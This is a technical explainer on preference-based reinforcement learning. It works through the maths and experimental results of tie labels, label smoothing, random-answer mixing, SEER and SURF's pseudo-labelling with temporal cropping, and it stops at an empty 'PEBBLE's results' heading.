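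With a label of 0.5, the preference loss becomes the average of the losses for the two opposite answers:

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log P - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-P)$$

For a tie, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap is *P* − 0.5, so training pushes the gap towards zero from either side. If the reward model predicts a reward sum 2 higher for one clip, *P* is 0.88 and the gradient is 0.38, so a training step narrows the gap. If the two predicted sums are already equal, the gradient is zero and the tie label does not change the reward model.

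The loss on a tie is at least log 2, or about 0.69, even when the reward model gives both clips an equal chance of being preferred. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the minimum average loss therefore depends on the share of ties. If 40% of the answers are ties, a perfect reward model still has an average loss of at least 0.28. In their Atari experiments, this minimum was high for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none.

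Christiano and colleagues argue that ties give the reward model significant information as long as they aren't too common. One reason is that a choice among three answers can carry up to log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two. A tie also shows that the difference between the two clips is small, whereas a clear preference doesn't show how large it is. If the teacher declines to compare a pair, they leave it out of the data, so it has no effect on the reward model.

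B-Pref includes a scripted teacher for each of these responses. Both use a threshold that rises as the agent improves:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times \bar{R}$$

Here *H* is the clip length, *T* is the episode length and R̄ is the current policy's average return. If the agent averages 600 per 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step clip earns 30 and the threshold is 3. One teacher calls two clips equal if their true total rewards differ by less than 3. The other skips the pair if both clips earn less than 3, because neither shows anything worth rewarding.

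On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found both of these teachers more useful than one that always gave a correct, clear answer. This error-free teacher never reports a tie. If the totals are exactly equal, it picks the second clip.

A likely explanation is that clear labels on nearly equal clips train the reward model to separate them too strongly. Suppose the true total rewards are 30.0 and 30.1. The error-free teacher labels the pair 1, just as it would if the totals were 3 and 30, so training pushes the predicted totals far apart even though the clips look almost the same.

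Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in the driving game Enduro, where points accumulate with the car's speed. When two nearly identical clips differed by one point, their scripted teacher still named a winner. The reward model never fitted many of these answers, and its loss stayed at more than four times the floor. But it learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the agent played well, so the overly fine distinctions seem to have been more useless than harmful in that game.

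The result on Quadruped is a good reason to offer human teachers "equal" and "skip" buttons. But people won't apply a threshold as consistently as a program does, so the gain may be smaller.

### How smoothing limits the reward gap

Label smoothing deals with a different kind of doubt, namely that a clear answer may be wrong or may deserve less than complete confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for image classifiers. B-Pref's version is

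$$\hat{y} = 0.9\,y + 0.05$$

A label of 1 becomes 0.95, a label of 0 becomes 0.05, and a tie stays at 0.5.

For a clip that the teacher preferred, the gradient with respect to the gap changes from P − 1 to P − 0.95. The original gradient is always negative, so training never stops widening the gap. The new one is zero when *P* is 0.95, and the gap at that point is

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \log 19 \approx 2.94$$

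If the gap is smaller than 2.94, training widens it, and if it is larger, training narrows it. Substituting the logistic function into the loss shows where the second effect comes from:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \log(1 + e^{-\Delta}) + 0.05\,\Delta$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for a correct prediction, and the second is a penalty on the gap. At a gap of 10, the ordinary loss is nearly zero but the smoothed loss is 0.50. The smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94, where it is about 0.20.

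PEBBLE's tanh output already limits the gap between two clips' total predicted rewards, but for 50-step clips that limit is 100. The target gap under label smoothing is only 2.94, an average difference of 0.06 per step. With one-step clips, the tanh output limits the gap to 2, so the model can't reach the smoothing target.

One drawback is that smoothing sets the same target for every clear preference, however strong. Suppose a teacher prefers clip A to B, B to C, and A to C. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the three gaps can't all equal the target of 2.94. The total loss is lowest when the gaps between A and B and between B and C are each 2.31, which makes the gap between A and C 4.62. The ranking stays the same, but smoothing pulls the gap between A and C down towards 2.94, even though A may be far better than C.

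Smoothing also can't replace a tie label. If the totals are 30.0 and 30.1 and the teacher names a winner, the target gap under smoothing is still 2.94, while under a tie label it would be zero. Combining smoothing with SURF would also need care, because SURF uses the model's own labels only when its confidence exceeds 0.99 or 0.999, well above smoothing's target of 0.95.

### Allowing for random answers in the predictor

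B-Pref credits its smoothing rule to Christiano and colleagues and to Ibarz and colleagues, but both of those teams changed the prediction and left the label alone. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the human "responds uniformly at random". Ibarz and colleagues write the same assumption as a formula:

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

This method is easy to confuse with B-Pref's rule because the numbers are the same. Here, the cross-entropy loss compares the original label, 1 or 0, with the mixed prediction. A random answer is right half the time, so the assumption implies a 5% error rate on pairs where one clip is obviously better. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates of 5% to 10% in their human experiments.

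The change allows for mistakes on lopsided pairs, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as almost impossible. When the two clips' ratings differ by 10, the model predicts that the teacher will choose the lower-rated clip only about once in 22,000 answers. Christiano and colleagues argue that people make some errors at a constant rate, however large the difference. For example, a person can click the wrong button on any pair.

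The two methods treat a wrong answer very differently. Suppose the model correctly puts one clip ahead and the teacher picks the other by mistake. The table gives the loss, followed in brackets by the strength of the gradient that pulls the gap towards the mistake:

| Gap in favour of the better clip | Ordinary loss | Smoothed label | Mixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.69 (0.45) | 0.69 (0.45) |
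| 2 | 2.13 (0.88) | 2.03 (0.83) | 1.85 (0.60) |
| 5 | 5.01 (0.99) | 4.76 (0.94) | 2.88 (0.11) |
| 10 | 10.00 (1.00) | 9.50 (0.95) | 2.99 (0.001) |

The mixed prediction never falls below 0.05, so its loss can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0. As the gap grows, the loss flattens and the wrong answer loses nearly all its influence. The smoothed loss keeps growing by 0.95 for each unit of gap, so the wrong answer keeps about 95% of its usual influence.

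Smoothing does offer some indirect protection, because it discourages gaps as large as 5 or 10. At smoothing's target gap of 2.94, a wrong answer gives a loss of 2.85 and a pull of 0.90. With a mixed prediction, the same gap gives a loss of 2.35 and a pull of 0.45.

For correct answers, mixing sets no target for the gap. The loss for a preferred clip is −log(0.9P + 0.05), which keeps falling towards 0.05 as *P* approaches 1. Training can therefore keep widening the gap, though more and more weakly. Stopping the predicted rewards from drifting apart requires smoothing or some other limit. Mixing is better for reducing the effect of occasional wrong answers.

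Mixing has a drawback early in training, when the reward model is more likely to be wrong than the teacher. The table also applies when the teacher is right and the model is badly mistaken. If the model prefers the worse clip by 5, mixing reduces the pull of the teacher's correction from 0.99 to 0.11. With only a few hundred answers, weakening such corrections could do significant harm to the reward model.

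Christiano and colleagues write that their modifications helped in early experiments. Their published tests remove parts of the method one at a time, but none removes the random-answer assumption, so it is unknown how much mixing helped in practice.

### B-Pref's test of smoothing

Lee and colleagues tested smoothing where it seemed most likely to help, with a scripted teacher that sometimes gives wrong answers. PEBBLE learned to make Walker walk from 500 queries, 50 per session. The teacher reversed each correct answer with 10% probability, so about 50 of the 500 labels were wrong. (One list of settings in the appendix gives the error rate as 0, which must be a misprint, since a rate of 0 would make this teacher identical to the error-free one.) Lee and colleagues ran the experiment five times and compared the learning curves with and without smoothing.

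They describe the gains as marginal and conclude that smoothing is ineffective against wrong labels. They suggest other techniques for future work, including label flipping and penalties on large network weights.

The formula helps explain the result. If 10% of a large number of answers about the same pair are wrong, the average label is 0.9, and the wrong answers already limit the gap to log 9, or 2.20, under the ordinary loss. Smoothing lowers the average label to 0.86 and the gap to 1.82. The better clip still scores higher, but smoothing does not help the model identify which answers were wrong.

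PEBBLE seldom queries similar pairs more than once, so a single wrong label can lead the reward model to rank the worse clip higher. With smoothing, that label trains the model toward a gap of 2.94 in the wrong direction instead of an unlimited one, which limits the error but doesn't correct it. The method of Cheng and colleagues instead tries to identify suspect labels and then drops or reverses them.

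The smoothing may also have been too weak for this teacher. A label of 0.95 corresponds to an error rate of 5%, half the teacher's actual rate of 10%. Labels of 0.9 and 0.1 would have matched that rate, but Lee and colleagues report only one setting, on one task with one budget. The experiment is fair evidence against expecting much from mild smoothing, but it didn't test PEBBLE with the mixed prediction that Christiano and colleagues had used.

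### SEER's case for smoothing

Fengshuo Bai and colleagues give smoothing more credit in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning Via Aligned Experience Estimation*, where it is one part of the SEER method. Their concern is overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its few training examples too closely and predicts poorly on new ones. They point out that a label of 1 can be matched exactly only by an infinite gap, and argue that chasing this impossible target makes the reward model worse. Their rule is

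$$y = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda,\ \lambda) & \text{if the teacher prefers the first clip} \\ (0.5,\ 0.5) & \text{for a tie} \end{cases}$$

They set λ to 0.05, which gives exactly the same labels as B-Pref's rule.

SEER also changes how the agent learns from the reward. It trains a second, conservative value function using only actions already in the replay buffer, so it can't assign inflated values to actions the agent has never tried. An extra term in the policy's training, called policy regularisation, keeps the policy close to the one derived from this value function. For the robot tasks, SEER builds on the learning algorithm TD3, while PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic.

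Bai and colleagues compared SEER with PEBBLE, SURF and MRN on 15 tasks in which the agent collected its own experience. Nine were puzzles or construction tasks with a fixed set of moves, and six were robot tasks from the Control Suite and Meta-World. An error-free scripted teacher gave the answers, with budgets ranging from 100 for Cheetah to 4,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. SEER did better than the other preference-based methods on most of the robot tasks. On Cheetah it reached 96% of the best performance with its 100 answers, and on one construction task it exceeded PEBBLE's average performance with 30% of the samples.

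They also trained SEER on recorded behaviour with real human preferences, using between 100 and 1,000 labels per task. These are the average scores for three groups of four tasks:

| Tasks | Standard reward network | Best other preference method | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a four-legged robot through a maze | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.7 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 83.7 | 91.5 |
| Lifting a block and moving a can | 72.8 | 79.3 | 77.0 |

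The lead is clear in the first two groups, but these scores don't show how much smoothing contributed, because the methods differ in how they train the policy as well as in how they treat labels.

Two further experiments come closer to separating the effects of SEER's parts. First, Bai and colleagues removed the policy regularisation on Cheetah and Quadruped, and performance fell. So at least some of SEER's advantage comes from the conservative value estimate, which doesn't involve labels. Second, they varied λ and concluded that smoothing improves performance but too much harms it, and that smaller values work better on harder tasks and larger values on easier ones. They show this comparison only as curves and don't state the size of the effect.

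That pattern fits the drawback of a fixed target. A harder task may require the reward model to distinguish several levels of quality, and a large λ shrinks the reward gap available to separate them. With λ at 0.2, the target gap is only log 4, or 1.39. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and Bai and colleagues don't offer it.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two papers differ on how useful smoothing is, but their experiments don't contradict each other. Lee and colleagues tested whether smoothing protects PEBBLE from wrong answers. Bai and colleagues compared SEER with PEBBLE using only correct answers, so any benefit from smoothing there must have had another cause, such as keeping the reward model from becoming overconfident about a small set of labels. With only 100 answers, the reward network can easily fit every label by relying on accidental features of the clips,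 and with smoothing, training at least doesn't push the network to exaggerate those features.

Smoothing may also work better when combined with SEER's other parts. If it keeps the predicted rewards moderate, the value function accumulates smaller errors, which may make the conservative estimate more accurate. Bai and colleagues show that policy regularisation reduces overestimated values on Cheetah, but they don't report a similar measurement for smoothing.

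The missing experiment would run PEBBLE with and without smoothing, changing nothing else, using both error-free and unreliable teachers at several budgets. Until someone runs it, the main argument for adding smoothing to PEBBLE is that smoothing is easy to add. It takes one line of code and no extra answers from the teacher, and neither paper found any harm from a λ of 0.05.

Both smoothing and the random-answer assumption treat all clear answers as equally doubtful. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier methods for handling wrong labels performed well when a fixed proportion of answers was flipped at random. But human errors may depend on what the clips show. For instance, a teacher might consistently prefer a slow gait to a better, faster one because the fast gait looks clumsy. Smoothing would reduce the gap between their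 predicted rewards, but the slow gait would still get the higher reward, and asking the same teacher more questions would reinforce the mistake.

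## Adding unlabelled and shortened clips: SURF's objective

A feedback budget of 100 gives the reward model 100 labelled pairs, while the replay buffer contains millions of pairs that no teacher has judged. Without taking more of the teacher's time, SURF trains on some of those unlabelled pairs and shortens clips to get many training examples from each of the teacher's answers.

### The two parts of the loss

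SURF keeps PEBBLE's cross-entropy loss *L* for labelled pairs and adds the same loss for unlabelled pairs, with a weight and a filter:

$$L_{\text{SURF}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(\sigma_l^0, \sigma_l^1, y) \;+\; \lambda\, L(\sigma_u^0, \sigma_u^1, \hat{y})\; \mathbb{1}[C > \tau] \,\Big]$$

The subscript *l* marks a labelled pair and *u* an unlabelled one, and the expectation averages over pairs of each kind. The teacher's answer is *y*, which the pseudo-label ŷ replaces for unlabelled pairs, and λ sets the weight of the unlabelled pairs. The final factor equals 1 if the model's confidence *C* is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so low-confidence unlabelled pairs don't contribute to the loss.

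The pseudo-label names whichever clip the reward model already rates higher. With *P* as the predicted probability that the teacher prefers σ¹,

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } P < 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad C = \max(P,\, 1-P)$$

If *P* is 0.996, the pseudo-label is 1 and the confidence is 0.996. If *P* is 0.02, the pseudo-label is 0 and the confidence is 0.98. Two clips with equal predicted totals have a confidence of 0.5, which is below the threshold, so pseudo-labels are never ties and only the teacher can label two clips as equally good.

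Park and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Joint positions and similar measurements | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Weight λ | 1 | 1 for Cheetah, 0.1 for Walker and Quadruped |
| Unlabelled pairs per labelled pair in a batch | 4 | 1 |
| Confidence threshold τ | 0.999 for Cheetah, opening a window and sweeping an object into a hole; 0.99 for the rest | 0.99 |
| Stored segment length | 60 steps | 60 for Cheetah, 54 for Walker and Quadruped |
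| Length after cropping | 45 to 55 steps | 45 to 55 for Cheetah, 48 to 52 for Walker and Quadruped |

At each feedback session, SURF also draws a pool of unlabelled pairs uniformly at random from the replay buffer. The pool is 100 times the size of the labelled set if the total budget is below 1,000 queries and 10 times its size otherwise. A Walker session with 10 queries therefore comes with 1,000 unlabelled pairs. Park and colleagues limited the pool only to save computing time. SURF chooses the teacher's queries by ensemble disagreement, so the teacher labels pairs on which the reward networks differ, while the pseudo-labels cover pairs on which a network's prediction is already confident.

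The design comes from image classification. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) let a classifier label a photograph they had only flipped or slightly shifted. If the classifier's confidence was at least 0.95, they trained it to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. With 250 labelled photographs from ten classes, this method reached about 95% accuracy, compared with about 50% for ordinary pseudo-labelling, which doesn't use distorted copies.

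Like FixMatch, SURF uses a weight of 1 and draws more unlabelled than labelled examples, because many of the unlabelled ones fall below the threshold. It uses a shortened pair of clips where FixMatch uses a distorted photograph.

### How the threshold filters a batch

A confidence threshold is equivalent to a minimum reward gap between the two clips:

$$|\Delta| > \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

This is 4.6 for a threshold of 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. Over 60 steps, the predicted rewards must differ by an average of about 0.08 or 0.12 per step.

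Suppose a batch contains one labelled pair and four unlabelled ones, whose gaps are 1, 3, 5 and 8. The gradient column gives the size of the pull on the gap if the program trains on the same uncropped pair that it labelled:

| Gap | Confidence | Loss | Gradient | Passes 0.99 | Passes 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | Yes | No |
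| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of 0.99 keeps two pairs, and 0.999 keeps one. A high threshold also discards the pairs with the largest gradients. The gradient of the preference loss is the prediction minus the label, so for a pseudo-label its size is 1 − C. Any pair that passes 0.99 therefore has a gradient smaller than 0.01, and a threshold of 0.999 lowers that limit to 0.001.

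If the reward model gives a probability of 0.7 to the clip the teacher prefers, the labelled pair's gradient is 0.3. The four unlabelled pairs have an average gradient of about 0.0018 at the lower threshold, counting the two rejected pairs as zero, so the labelled pair's gradient is about 170 times as large.

According to *PbRL*, a blog post with notes on the SURF paper and its public reviews, a reviewer asked why pairs with such a small loss should improve the result so much. The reply was that high thresholds are common and well supported in semi-supervised learning. That is true, but it doesn't explain how these pairs help. In FixMatch, the altered copy provides most of the signal. When Sohn and colleagues trained on mildly altered copies instead of heavily distorted ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

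### Temporal cropping

SURF's version of the altered copy is temporal cropping, which cuts a shorter stretch out of each clip and keeps the pair's label:

1. The program starts with a pair of segments, each 60 steps long.
2. It picks one random length between 45 and 55 steps and uses it for both segments.
3. It picks a random starting point in each segment separately. At a length of 50, for instance, one crop might cover steps 1 to 50 and the other steps 8 to 57.
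4. It computes the loss on the two shortened clips, using the label of the original pair.

The program crops both labelled and unlabelled pairs. The published algorithm assigns an unlabelled pair its pseudo-label before cropping, so it predicts the label from the full segments and computes the loss on the shortened ones.

A crop of length 55 can start at six points in each segment, which gives 36 possible crops of the pair. A crop of length 45 can start at 16 points, which gives 256. Across all lengths, each pair has 1,441 versions. These overlap heavily, so they provide far less information than 1,441 separate answers would, but they make it harder for the network to fit a label by memorising one exact sequence of states. Because each segment has its own starting point, the network also compares different parts of the two gaits, such as a left stride in one clip and a right stride in the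 other.

Both crops need the same length because extra steps alone can raise a crop's total predicted reward. If the model predicts a reward of 0.5 at every step of both segments, a 55-step crop totals 27.5 and a 45-step crop totals 22.5. With that gap of 5, the model would predict a 99.3% chance that the longer crop is preferred, although the two are equally good.

### How a crop strengthens the signal

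Cropping changes the prediction but not the label, so it can make a pair's tiny gradient much larger. For example, if a 60-step pair has a gap of 5 spread evenly over the steps, a 45-step crop has a gap of 3.75. The confidence falls from 0.993 to 0.977, and the gradient more than triples, from 0.0067 to 0.023.

The effect is greater when the difference comes from a few steps. Suppose the model predicts 0.4 at every step of σ⁰, which adds up to 24. For σ¹ it predicts 0.4 for the first 50 steps and 0.9 for the last ten, which adds up to 29. The gap is again 5, so the pseudo-label favours σ¹. If the program crops both clips to 45 steps and keeps the first 45 of σ¹, each clip totals 18. The prediction is then 0.5 but the label is still 1, so the gradient is 0.5, about 75 times as large as before cropping.

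This update raises the predicted reward for the first 45 steps of σ¹, which the model had rated no better than σ⁰. If the last ten steps show a gripper closing on a handle, the earlier ones probably show it approaching, and a higher reward for approaching would help the agent learn. If the earlier steps didn't contribute to the success, the update rewards them wrongly. These figures follow from the loss formula. Park and colleagues didn't measure the gradients, so we don't know how much of SURF's gain comes from this effect.

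### When the crop removes the decisive moment

Park and colleagues assume that a teacher would keep the same preference if a clip were slightly shifted or resized. According to *PbRL*, one of the paper's reviewers called this assumption too strong, and Park and colleagues replied by pointing to the success of cropping in computer vision. That comparison is limited because removing the last steps of a robot clip may cut out the robot's fall, while a photograph of a dog usually still shows a dog after one edge is cropped.

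The blog post also explains that the stored segments have 60 steps because the program keeps five extra steps on either side of the 50 the teacher sees. A crop can therefore include up to five steps the teacher never saw and leave out up to ten that the teacher did see.

That is enough to reverse a preference. Suppose one Walker moves steadily and earns a true reward of 0.6 at every step. The other is faster and earns 0.7, but it falls at step 46 and earns nothing afterwards:

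| Part of the segment | Steady walker | Fast walker that falls | Better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 6 to 55, which the teacher sees | 30.0 | 28.0 | Steady |
| Steps 1 to 45, one possible crop | 27.0 | 31.5 | Fast |

The teacher correctly prefers the steady walker. The crop contains none of the fall, so the fast walker is now better, but the steady one is still labelled as preferred. Training on this crop lowers the predicted reward for walking fast. A crop that includes a few steps of the fall can also be mislabelled, because the fast walker's earlier lead may outweigh them. Across all lengths and starting points, about 21% of this pair's crops are mislabelled.

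The other 79% still push in the right direction, and lowering the reward of a gait that leads to a fall may be useful. The example is also a close comparison. If the teacher's preferred clip had won by 15 points instead of 2, no crop could have reversed the order. Cropping is most likely to reverse the order when a brief event near the edge of the clip decides a close comparison.

### Label smoothing and the threshold

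Label smoothing would probably leave SURF with few pseudo-labels, because it trains toward a gap of 2.94 and even SURF's lower threshold requires 4.6.

Some pairs could still pass, because gaps add up along a ranking. With three ranked clips, smoothing puts the best 4.62 ahead of the worst, which would narrowly pass a threshold of 0.99 but fail one of 0.999. A pool of random pairs contains some pairs with such large gaps, though fewer than it would if training could widen every gap freely.

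If the pseudo-labels were smoothed as well, training would reduce the model's confidence in the pairs the filter had selected. For an uncropped pair with a gap of 5, the gradient would change from −0.0067 to 0.043, reversing direction and becoming over six times as large.

The random-answer assumption in Christiano's method could make the filter reject everything, because the mixed prediction never exceeds 0.95. To avoid this, the program would have to apply the threshold to the prediction before mixing.

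With smoothing, a lower threshold such as 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2, would let more pairs through. This conflict is derived from the formulas. Park and colleagues didn't test SURF with smoothed labels, so it's unknown whether SURF would work as well with a lower threshold.

### What each part contributes

Park and colleagues tested PEBBLE with pseudo-labels, with cropping and with both on three tasks. They allowed 100 queries for Walker, 400 for opening a window and 10,000 for hammering a nail.

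On Walker, pseudo-labels alone significantly improved both learning speed and the final score. Cropping helped PEBBLE with or without pseudo-labels, and the combination did best. The pattern was the same on the two Meta-World tasks. Park and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't give a separate number for each part.

Pseudo-labels succeed even without cropping, although their gradients are small. This may be partly because the teacher's labels also stop producing large gradients once the network fits them, which doesn't take long with 100 answers. The reward model trains with Adam, which scales its steps to the size of recent gradients, so small gradients can still move the weights. Widening the gap in one pair also changes the predicted rewards of similar states in other pairs, some of which then pass the threshold. Nobody has tested this explanation on SURF.

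Extra training may also account for some of the gain. The commands that Park and colleagues published with their code give SURF more updates of the reward model than PEBBLE. The setting that controls these updates is 1,000 for SURF and 50 for PEBBLE on Walker, and 20 and 10 on the hammer task. The versions in the ablation may have differed in the same way. A fair test would run PEBBLE with the higher setting too, although training longer on 100 labels alone could cause more overfitting.

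The number of queries also affects how much SURF helps. On Walker, Park and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE at budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries. SURF did better at all four, and its advantage was largest at 50 and 100, as one would expect if the extra pairs make up for missing answers.

### Cropping against scaling and noise

Other researchers had altered states to help agents learn policies. Park and colleagues applied two of their methods to PEBBLE's reward model, again on Walker with 100 queries. Random amplitude scaling multiplies the states in a clip by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Gaussian noise adds a random number with a standard deviation of 1 to each state variable.

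Scaling improved on PEBBLE, but cropping improved on it more. Adding noise made performance worse. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is large for a joint angle in radians (57 degrees), so the result is weak evidence about milder noise. Cropping has the advantage of using only states the robot reached, whereas scaling a state by 1.2 can produce a physically impossible body position.

In the appendix experiment, simply combining cropping with either of the other methods brought no further improvement, though the paper's main text suggests that scaling and cropping might work well together.

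### Sensitivity to the settings

Park and colleagues varied one setting at a time on Walker with 100 queries:

| Setting | Values tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.999 | Little difference, except that 0.95 was worse |
| Unlabelled pairs per labelled pair | 1, 2, 4, 7 | Little difference, with a slight drop at 7 |
| Weight of the unlabelled loss | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | More room for improvement than with the threshold or the batch ratio |
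| Cropping range, in steps either way | 2, 5, 10, 20 | All better than no cropping, with 20 slightly below 10 |

SURF tested the cropping range on PEBBLE without pseudo-labels. The slight decline at a range of 20 fits the fall example, since a wider range allows shorter crops, which leave out more of what the teacher saw.

FixMatch did best with a threshold of 0.95, which was too low for SURF. Park and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains the difference. A classifier with ten classes starts from a confidence of 0.1, whereas a choice between two clips starts from 0.5, so reaching 0.95 is less impressive for SURF. In FixMatch, raising the threshold to 0.97 or 0.99 did little harm, but a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity.

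SURF did slightly worse with seven unlabelled pairs per labelled one, the ratio used in FixMatch. Park and colleagues expect that the larger number makes the reward model overfit to the unlabelled data. The weight on the unlabelled loss deserves the most attention from anyone who uses the method. They kept it at 1 for simplicity and say that tuning it further would probably improve results. But tuning it for a new task would require a way to measure success, and a person who relies on comparisons may have no true reward to measure it with.

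### Learning from camera images

Park and colleagues also tested SURF on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped when the agent saw only colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. They trained the policy with DrQ-v2, an algorithm designed to learn from images, instead of soft actor-critic. SURF performed significantly better than PEBBLE with the same number of queries. On Walker, with 200 queries, its score was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward.

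Park and colleagues changed several settings for these tests. For Walker and Quadruped, they gave pseudo-labels a tenth of their usual weight and varied the crop length by only two steps either way. They don't give a reason, but it may be that early predictions from images are less reliable. They didn't combine temporal cropping with alterations to the images themselves in reward learning, and leave that to future work.

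### Near-identical clips with opposite labels

In *STRAPPER*, Kang, He and colleagues (2023) describe a weakness that isn't limited to cropping, which they call the similarity trap. Consistency regularisation, which trains a model to give similar clips the same label, assumes that small changes seldom alter the right label. But a person may reject a whole clip because of one step. In their example, most people would prefer a car that drives perfectly straight to one that weaves a little, unless the straight-driving car fails to avoid a pedestrian.

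Kang and colleagues added four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE and ran each three times. One was pseudo-labelling with a fixed threshold, as in SURF. The other three, including FixMatch, also trained the reward model to give consistent predictions when states were scaled by a random factor between 0.995 and 1.005. On Walker with 100 queries and Quadruped with 1,000, all four methods improved on PEBBLE, and the consistency methods did about as well as plain pseudo-labelling or better. On two manipulation tasks, with 400 and 2,000 queries, the three consistency methods did poorly.

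Kang and colleagues think the trap is more common in manipulation because handling objects requires precision. That is plausible, but a change of at most 0.5% would seldom turn a good clip into a bad one, so something else may have contributed. They also didn't apply this scaling to cropped clips in their test. In SURF's own experiments, cropping helped on two manipulation tasks, which suggests that consistency can work in manipulation if the alteration is suitable.

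Their solution, peer regularisation, discourages the model from giving every pair the same label. For each pair, it subtracts the loss that the pair would have had with the label of another, randomly chosen pair. If half of those random labels are 1 and half are 0, the average loss for a pair with label 1 becomes

$$-\log P - \Big[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-P)\Big] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{P}{1-P} = -\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

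The gradient is −0.5 regardless of the gap, so confident pairs affect training as much as uncertain ones. This avoids tiny gradients, but it also gives confident mistakes the same influence. Kang and colleagues combined the method with temporal cropping and found that it matched or beat SURF and the other methods they compared on manipulation tasks. It lowered performance on locomotion tasks, which they attribute to weaker exploration.

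### Confident mistakes

A pseudo-label adds no information about what the teacher wants. If the reward model wrongly scores crouching above walking, its pseudo-labels will repeat that mistake, and training on them will reinforce it. The threshold removes only low-confidence predictions, so confident mistakes remain in the training data.

The teacher can correct such a mistake fairly easily if asked to compare the right clips. Suppose the model scores a crouching clip 6 higher than a walking clip. A pseudo-label on the uncropped pair widens this gap with a gradient of 0.0025. If the teacher judges the same pair and chooses walking, that answer narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.9975, about 400 times as large. Cropping reduces this advantage because it can give the wrong pseudo-label a larger gradient.

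However, the teacher may never see that pair. SURF chooses questions by ensemble disagreement, which is close to zero if all three reward networks confidently predict that the teacher would prefer crouching. The wrong label would then pass the confidence threshold, and SURF would not ask the teacher about the pair. Answers to related questions might still reveal the mistake, as might new clips on which the networks disagree once the policy begins to crouch.

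*LEASE* (2024) adds a second filter, accepting a pseudo-label only if the model's predicted probability is high and its uncertainty is low. This can reject pairs whose high predicted probability is unreliable. An error that every network shares could still pass both filters.

Researchers in semi-supervised learning call this self-reinforcement confirmation bias. *SemiReward* (2023) points out that a fixed threshold like FixMatch's also limits how much unlabelled data a model can use and can leave some classes with too many pseudo-labels. Newer methods adjust the threshold as the model learns. SURF keeps its threshold fixed, but it can still accept more pairs as the model becomes more confident. Sohn and colleagues describe the same effect in FixMatch as a natural curriculum. This effect protects the model early in training only if the model is properly uncertain at that stage, and a network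 that has fitted ten answers very closely may be too confident.

Researchers have since applied the same approach to reward models for language models. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on a sixteenth of the labels in a large collection of preferences between written answers. They then used the model to label the remaining pairs, kept those with a confidence of at least 0.8, and trained it again. They did this three times. The model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 69% to 84%, compared with 86% for a model trained on all the labels. They warn that a weak initial model could produce poor pseudo-labels and spread its errors through later rounds. That sixteenth was about 44,000 labels, far more than a robot's teacher would provide.

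*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) labels single written answers instead of pairs, by checking whether each answer's predicted reward is above a threshold. Its theoretical guarantee likewise depends on a model that already separates good answers from bad ones by a sufficient margin.

Another way to avoid self-confirmation is to get the pseudo-labels from somewhere other than the reward model. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a network already trained on large collections of video to convert each clip into a list of numbers, so that clips showing similar behaviour are close together. A procedure called optimal transport then matches the unlabelled clips to the labelled ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. If clip A resembles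 a clip that the teacher preferred and clip B resembles the one the teacher rejected, the method labels A as preferred to B.

For a single labelled pair with winner *w* and loser *l*, let *m* be the strength of each match. The score in favour of A is

$$S = m_{wA}\, m_{lB} - m_{wB}\, m_{lA}$$

If A matches the winner at 0.8 and the loser at 0.2, and B matches the winner at 0.2 and the loser at 0.8, the score is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60. With several labelled pairs, the method adds up the scores from each and discards unlabelled pairs whose total is too close to zero.

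Luu and colleagues started with ten labelled pairs and drew unlabelled pairs from recorded behaviour, using 10,000 for locomotion and 50,000 for Meta-World. They report better results than earlier methods for recorded data when labels were scarce, and they learned useful rewards for tasks on a real robot. Since the reward model doesn't label the pairs, its early mistakes can't become labels. But the method depends on visual similarity, and a gripper that closes on a handle can look almost the same as one that misses it by a centimetre.

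## How many comparisons the methods save

With 1,400 comparisons from an error-free scripted teacher, PEBBLE did as well on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped as an agent that received the true reward. SURF improved on PEBBLE with as few as 100 comparisons. The human time saved depends on the length of the clips and on how the researchers trained the methods they compared. Other teams that ran both methods have had mixed results.

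### PEBBLE's results

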